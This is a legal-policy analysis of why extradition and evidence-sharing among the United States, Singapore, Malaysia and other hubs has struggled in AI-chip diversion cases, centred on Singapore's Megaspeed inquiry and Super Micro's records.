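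The United States suspended its surrender agreement with Hong Kong on 19 August 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory. The next day, on Beijing's instructions, Hong Kong suspended the agreement on mutual legal assistance. American prosecutors therefore cannot use either agreement to pursue the Hong Kong logistics workers mentioned in the Operation Gatekeeper charges. According to the US State Department, Hong Kong's chief executive had already refused an American surrender request in 2017 at Beijing's behest, the first such refusal since the 1997 handover.

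Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have no extradition treaty with the United States, but either can deport a foreign suspect under its immigration law. In 2020 Dubai police arrested Ramon Abbas, a Nigerian social-media celebrity, and within weeks the UAE expelled him to the United States, where he later pleaded guilty to money laundering. But neither can deport its own citizens, and the UAE's constitution also forbids extraditing Emirati citizens.

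### The dual-criminality argument

Dual criminality is the requirement that conduct be a crime in both states before one extradites or assists the other. It gives a diverter's lawyer a simple argument:

- The hub may extradite people only for conduct that is also a crime in the hub.
- Sending a commercial AI chip to China without a US licence is not a crime in the hub.
- The hub therefore may not extradite anyone for doing so.

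This should work well for a trader who told everyone the truth. For example, the United States wanted to try Ian Norris, the former head of the engineering company Morgan Crucible, for fixing prices. In *Norris v Government of the United States* (2008), the House of Lords held that price-fixing was not in itself a crime in England at the time of the alleged agreement, so Britain could not extradite him for it.

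But American prosecutors had also accused Norris of obstructing their investigation, which would have been a crime in England. Britain extradited him for that in 2010, and an American jury convicted him of conspiring to obstruct justice. The Lords had also said that a court comparing the two countries' laws should ask whether the alleged conduct would have been a crime at home, without trying to match the name and elements of the foreign offence.

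The main reply to the diverter's lawyer is to compare conduct rather than the names of offences, because prosecutors usually accuse diverters of lying as well as of lacking a licence. The US Supreme Court took this approach in *Collins v. Loisel* (1922), when it allowed the extradition to British India of a man accused of "cheating" a merchant out of jewellery. American law had no crime of that name, but the Court found it sufficient that obtaining goods by false pretences was a crime. Singapore's and Malaysia's offences of cheating descend from the Indian code under which he was charged.

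#### When the lie is about American sanctions

The decided case closest to chip diversion is probably that of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer. In December 2018, Canadian officers arrested her at the request of the United States while she was changing planes at Vancouver airport. American prosecutors accused her of misleading HSBC about Huawei's links with a company that did business in Iran.

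Canada had no equivalent sanctions on Iran by then. Meng's lawyers argued that a bank in Canada would have run no legal risk by handling the payments, so the alleged lie could not have been fraud there. In *United States v. Meng* (2020), a judge in British Columbia rejected this argument. She held that the essence of the alleged conduct was fraud, and that she could consider the American sanctions as background explaining why the lie mattered to HSBC. No court made a final decision on extradition, because Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors in September 2021 and they dropped the request.

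In a chip case, the supplier would be the party allegedly lied to, as HSBC was in Meng's case. A Singapore judge would not have to follow a Canadian decision, but Meng's argument looks weaker under Singapore's law than it did under Canada's, because fraud by false representation does not depend on any loss or risk to the person lied to.

Singapore's 1931 extradition treaty with the United States covers only the crimes it lists, which include obtaining goods by false pretences but not breaching chip controls. That crime resembles cheating, which requires that the victim was deceived, so defence lawyers would ask whether the supplier believed the lie. If the supplier's managers knew the truth, extradition might fail, even though Singapore could still prosecute the buyer in its own courts.

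#### Suspects from Singapore and Malaysia

In an earlier diversion case, Singapore arrested four people in October 2011 at the request of the United States. American prosecutors had charged all four over radio modules that went to Iran, some of which were later found in roadside bombs in Iraq, and two of them separately over military antennas. In *Wong Yuh Lan v Public Prosecutor* (2012), the High Court released the two who faced only the module charges but allowed the extradition of the other two, who later pleaded guilty. The split result suggests that an extradition request can fail when the court compares the alleged conduct with Singapore's own offences.

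Lim Yong Nam, one of the two suspects the court released, travelled to Indonesia in 2014. Police there detained him at American request, and Indonesia sent him to the United States in 2016, although the two countries have no extradition treaty. He pleaded guilty and received a 40-month sentence. The Singapore ruling had not ended the American case against him, so he risked arrest again when he travelled.

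Malaysia extradited Mun Chol Myong, a North Korean businessman, to the United States in March 2021. US prosecutors accused him of laundering money through American banks while supplying luxury goods to North Korea. The case is an encouraging but imperfect precedent for prosecutors who want to present a chip case as fraud or laundering. UN sanctions, which Malaysia enforces, also forbid luxury exports to North Korea, but no UN measure forbids selling AI chips to a Chinese internet company.

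Under the rule of specialty, a state that obtains extradition may normally try the person only for the offences on which the other state agreed to surrender them. If American prosecutors won extradition for fraud by alleging that a suspect lied to Dell, they might have to leave out the export-control charges and win on the fraud charge alone.

Singapore also generally refuses mutual legal assistance over conduct that would not be a crime there. The Attorney-General will therefore probably have to refuse an American request for bank records if it describes only a missing US licence. A request that describes a false statement to a supplier has a much better chance of succeeding.

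### Singapore's inquiry into Megaspeed

The Megaspeed inquiry never reached a ruling on dual criminality. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said on 12 November 2026 that, in February 2025, police and customs officers had begun investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, and the people who controlled them. The officers suspected false declarations connected to server purchases. No foreign government had asked for the investigation.

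On 24 June 2025, BIS officials visited Megaspeed, with its consent, to check on goods it had received. Singapore's authorities had already been investigating for four months, and the ministry says they learned of the United States' interest in the company through this visit. Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, attended. Police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport because she was not based in Singapore and they wanted to ensure she remained available.

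The ministry describes Huang as Megaspeed's chief executive and chairperson at the time and one of its key controllers. But according to *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026), company records show that she left on 10 November 2023, more than nineteen months before the BIS visit. A supplier that looked up Megaspeed's directors in 2025 would not have found her.

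#### The requests about Super Micro

The police needed foreign records because the servers had left Singapore. They sought information about Super Micro, which the ministry says gave "limited cooperation".

On 7 July 2025, Singapore's police and Attorney-General's Chambers met American officials and asked for help in securing the company's cooperation. From September, the police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. By November 2026, Singapore had still received only limited information or assistance about the company, according to the ministry.

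The ministry did not say whether Singapore had ever sent a formal request for mutual legal assistance. If Singapore only asked at meetings and in letters between police forces, the American agencies had no legal duty to compel Super Micro to produce anything. Singapore's complaint is much stronger if it sent a formal request and heard little for more than a year.

#### Insufficient evidence and a returned passport

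In February 2026 the police, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed any offence relating to the declarations, but concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day.

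A stern warning is not a conviction, and Singapore's High Court held in 2015 that it does not change the recipient's legal position. The ministry says Singapore has handled similar cases the same way.

The finding of insufficient evidence about the declarations is hard to interpret. It could mean that investigators were unable to get the records of the supplier, Super Micro, or that the suspect had nothing to do with the declarations. The ministry has not said that the records would have changed the result.

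Returning Huang's passport looks like a missed opportunity in hindsight, because she had been within reach of a court for eight months, though police cannot easily justify keeping an uncharged person in the country indefinitely. The United States knew where she was because its officials had met her, but there is no public sign that it asked Singapore to arrest or surrender her.

The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. The ministry has not named them or said where they are, and it is unclear whether any of them is among those American prosecutors charged in December 2026. Singapore generally does not try people in their absence, and it would need arrest warrants before requesting extradition.

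Singapore's options would depend on where the six are. Malaysian magistrates can endorse a Singapore arrest warrant, which is simpler than ordinary extradition, and Hong Kong has a surrender agreement with Singapore. China's extradition law forbids surrendering Chinese citizens, so a Chinese suspect in Shanghai could avoid a Singapore court by staying there.

### The American, Super Micro and Megaspeed accounts

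American agencies have said very little about the complaint. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not respond, and the Justice Department pointed to its March announcement of the arrest of Super Micro's co-founder but declined to say more.

This reticence has a plausible innocent explanation. Prosecutors preparing a trial involving a company's executives may not want foreign police to question the same witnesses, and American law keeps grand jury evidence secret unless a judge allows its release. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, acknowledged that law-enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information, but declined to speculate about the reasons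 in this case.

The need to keep an investigation secret explains the early months of delay better than the later ones. Singapore first asked in July 2025, eight months before the co-founder's arrest, when an American investigation might have been at a delicate stage. It was still complaining eight months after the arrest, when the charges were public. Preparing for trial could still justify withholding some records, but it is less clear why American officials could not have told Singapore which ones it would have to wait for.

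Super Micro disputes Singapore's description. *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend, says Megaspeed was ‘never’ its customer* (Gerut, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it had "fully cooperated" with American and Taiwanese officials, but that it was voluntarily providing information to Singapore and "engaging with all requests". A company can engage with every request and still hand over few documents, so this does not necessarily contradict the ministry. Without seeing the requests and the replies, outsiders can't tell whether Super Micro withheld useful records or Singapore asked for records that it did not have.

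Super Micro also said Megaspeed had never been its customer. If so, it may have no sales records on Megaspeed to hand over. Teo said Singapore believed Super Micro was involved in the transactions under investigation. Both statements could be true, because the inquiry covers several companies and another buyer could have resold Super Micro's servers. Neither Singapore nor the United States has charged Super Micro itself.

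Taiwan seems to have had a better experience with the company. In July 2026, Super Micro denied that the authorities had raided its Taiwan office and said it was cooperating with their investigation, according to Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026). In August, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people over 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia chips. Gerut reports that 74 allegedly reached China and that customs intercepted the rest.

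The nine include two former Super Micro employees and one former Nvidia employee, all of whom worked in Taiwan. They face charges of breach of trust and forgery over allegedly false records of data-centre inspections. Taiwan therefore also has a well-documented AI chip prosecution. Some of the suspects worked locally and customs had 56 of the servers, which gave Taiwan's prosecutors an advantage that Singapore's lacked in the Megaspeed inquiry.

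Megaspeed says it has cooperated with BIS's inspections and takes US export-control law "extremely seriously". Cheong reports that Megaspeed's chief executive, Tan Yong Pong, announced on 12 November that the company had hired an American law firm to count its chips and independently verify its compliance. Tan also promised to cooperate with other American authorities.

With a reliable count, investigators would know whether any chips were missing. But Megaspeed is paying for the count and may choose not to publish the result. The count also would not settle Singapore's inquiry, which concerns what companies declared when they bought servers. Those declarations could be true or false whether or not any chips are missing.

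### Malaysia's inquiry

Singapore's ministry said the servers it was investigating had gone to Malaysia, so Malaysian records could show whether they stayed. Malaysia's ministers gave several accounts of what they were doing about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. In the first, on 10 November 2026, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said Speedmatrix was not under investigation.

Three days later his ministry said it had never cleared either company. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that the ministry was working with customs to find out whether the companies had reexported any chips and, if so, whether they had done so lawfully. Officials had visited the data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but the ministry described the visits as routine monitoring, not an endorsement. According to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026), the ministry did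 not explain what the companies had not been "cleared" of.

On the same day, Johari offered to facilitate any formal request to investigate Speedmatrix (The Star, *Malaysia open to formal request to probe Speedmatrix, says Johari*, 2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that chips linked to the affair had left Malaysia (The Star, *No indication AI chips were exported from Malaysia in NVIDIA-Megaspeed case*, 2026). His statement is weak reassurance because customs was still checking and had no import permits on which to base a count.

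The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, then disclosed that police had since April 2025 been looking into American allegations of chip diversion through Malaysia. They were examining whether smugglers had used the country as a transit hub and whether local proxy companies had taken part, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). The trade ministry leads the work, which also involves the central bank, the tax authority, the communications regulator and customs.

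Johari's first statement and Saifuddin's can both be accurate if the police were investigating diversion in general rather than Speedmatrix. Still, it is odd that the minister in charge of the lead agency said nobody was investigating the best-known company in the affair and did not mention a nineteen-month-old police inquiry into the same trade.

The police are investigating under Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, which may cause problems later because they opened the inquiry three months before the country's chip permit requirement took effect. For shipments made before the requirement, a charge of giving customs false information may be more useful.

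#### What counts as a request

Singapore says it sought information from the United States and "other destination jurisdictions", which presumably included Malaysia, the known destination of the servers. Yet Johari said no formal request had come. Perhaps Singapore's police asked their Malaysian counterparts informally, and Johari was waiting for a formal request.

Malaysia's trade ministry says it is working closely with Singapore and the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). If so, it seems unnecessary for Malaysia to wait for a formal request. It can investigate a possible breach of its own law without one, as Singapore's investigation shows. A formal request matters mainly when another country wants Malaysia to compel someone to produce evidence for a foreign trial.

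Malaysia also complains of missing information. Johari said on 30 November that Nvidia needed to be more open about the companies buying its chips so that Malaysia could enforce its rules, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026). He also told Malaysian investors that "backdoor" deals were unacceptable. The next day he told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States to identify the importers, which is much the same information.

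### Why cooperation fails

Outsiders will find it hard to tell why a request for cooperation has failed, because a government that does not want to help can blame a gap in its law, and one that lacks evidence can look unwilling. The causes in these cases are gaps in the law, missing evidence, absent suspects and unwillingness, often in combination.

Gaps in local law do not seem to have held up Singapore's Megaspeed inquiry, where the police were investigating false declarations that would be crimes under local law. They are a bigger problem in Malaysia, where the weapons test limits the main statute, and for any hub that has no extradition treaty with the United States. These gaps get most of the attention because ministers in Singapore and Malaysia regularly say that they do not enforce unilateral controls.

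Singapore's investigators did not have enough evidence, and some of what they wanted was in the United States. American law provides at least two ways to compel a company to produce records for a foreign criminal case. The Justice Department can ask a federal judge for an order after receiving a foreign request. A foreign authority can also apply to the judge directly, even before charging anyone, although the judge may refuse. Super Micro is based in San Jose, California, so a court there could hear such an application. No application by Singapore is publicly known.

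Suspects who have left the country are the hardest problem to solve by agreement. Better evidence might let Singapore charge some of the six people it is investigating, but it would not bring them back. An early warning could help more. If the United States had told Singapore of its interest in Megaspeed before the investigation became public in early 2025, police might have interviewed some of the six while they were still in the country. This assumes American officials were already interested by then, which is not known.

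Governments can have good reason to refuse to help the United States, because the suspect's home country may retaliate. China detained two Canadians days after Canada arrested Meng and released them on the day she was allowed to go home. North Korea cut diplomatic relations with Malaysia over the surrender of Mun. A government asked to hand over a prominent Chinese executive in a chip case would have to expect pressure from China, a much larger trading partner than North Korea.

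The United States can also be unwilling to cooperate. On the public evidence, the Justice Department and the FBI had legal means to help Singapore get more information from Super Micro. They have not explained why Singapore received so little, though they may have had good reasons. Still, American officials who criticise hubs for tolerating diversion are in a weaker position when a hub's police say they are waiting for American records.

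| Jurisdiction | Main known obstacle to cooperation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Missing foreign records and absent suspects | Good, but mostly from Singapore's own account |
| Malaysia | A narrow chip law and poor import records | Good on the law; fair on the inquiry |
| Thailand | Unconfirmed; working treaties of both kinds exist | Thin |
| Hong Kong | Unwillingness, with both agreements suspended | Good on the agreements; thin on chip cases |
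| Taiwan | No extradition treaty with the United States | Good on the treaty; fair on sharing evidence |
| UAE | No extradition treaty with the United States, and a ban on surrendering citizens | Good on the law; thin on chip cases |
| United States | Unexplained limits on the help it gave Singapore | Fair; American agencies have not given their side |

### The mechanism under discussion

In November 2026, Singapore and the United States began to discuss a more regular arrangement. Teo met Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, in Washington during a visit on 12 and 13 November. Both sides agreed to keep talking about Megaspeed and, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026), to follow up on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to advanced American technology.

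Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that Singapore could help the United States check how companies use AI chips in Singapore (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). A week later, he said Singapore was working on information-sharing and on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). He called this complex because Singapore does not have full information on where the chips end up.

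The wording lets Singapore help without giving up its position on unilateral controls. Singapore would give American officials access and information, and those officials would apply American law. Neither government has published a draft, so it is not clear what "its own enforcement" would involve. Most likely, Singapore would agree in advance to end-use checks, send an officer to attend them and share some trade data. The two customs services already have a mutual assistance agreement, signed in 2014, so part of the legal basis may exist.

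Standing consent would make end-use checks faster and perhaps harder to prepare for. Sharing export declarations, which BIS does not normally see, could be more useful. If Singapore told BIS that a company was about to send fifty servers to Malaysia, BIS could compare the declaration with what the buyer had told the manufacturer and warn Singapore of any mismatch before the servers left.

Singapore may hesitate to share its companies' trade data routinely with a foreign government. The companies would object, and China might see a permanent arrangement as de facto enforcement of that government's export controls. Limiting the exchange to large shipments of advanced servers would partly address the companies' objection but do little to address China's.

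As Wong described it, the mechanism would mainly help the United States, while Singapore's complaint is about information it should have received from the United States. Asked whether the United States had done enough to help, he replied: "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming." The two governments could set a deadline for answering each other's requests and require a reason for any refusal. With those rules in 2025, Singapore's police would at least have known whether to keep waiting for the Justice Department or apply to a California court themselves.
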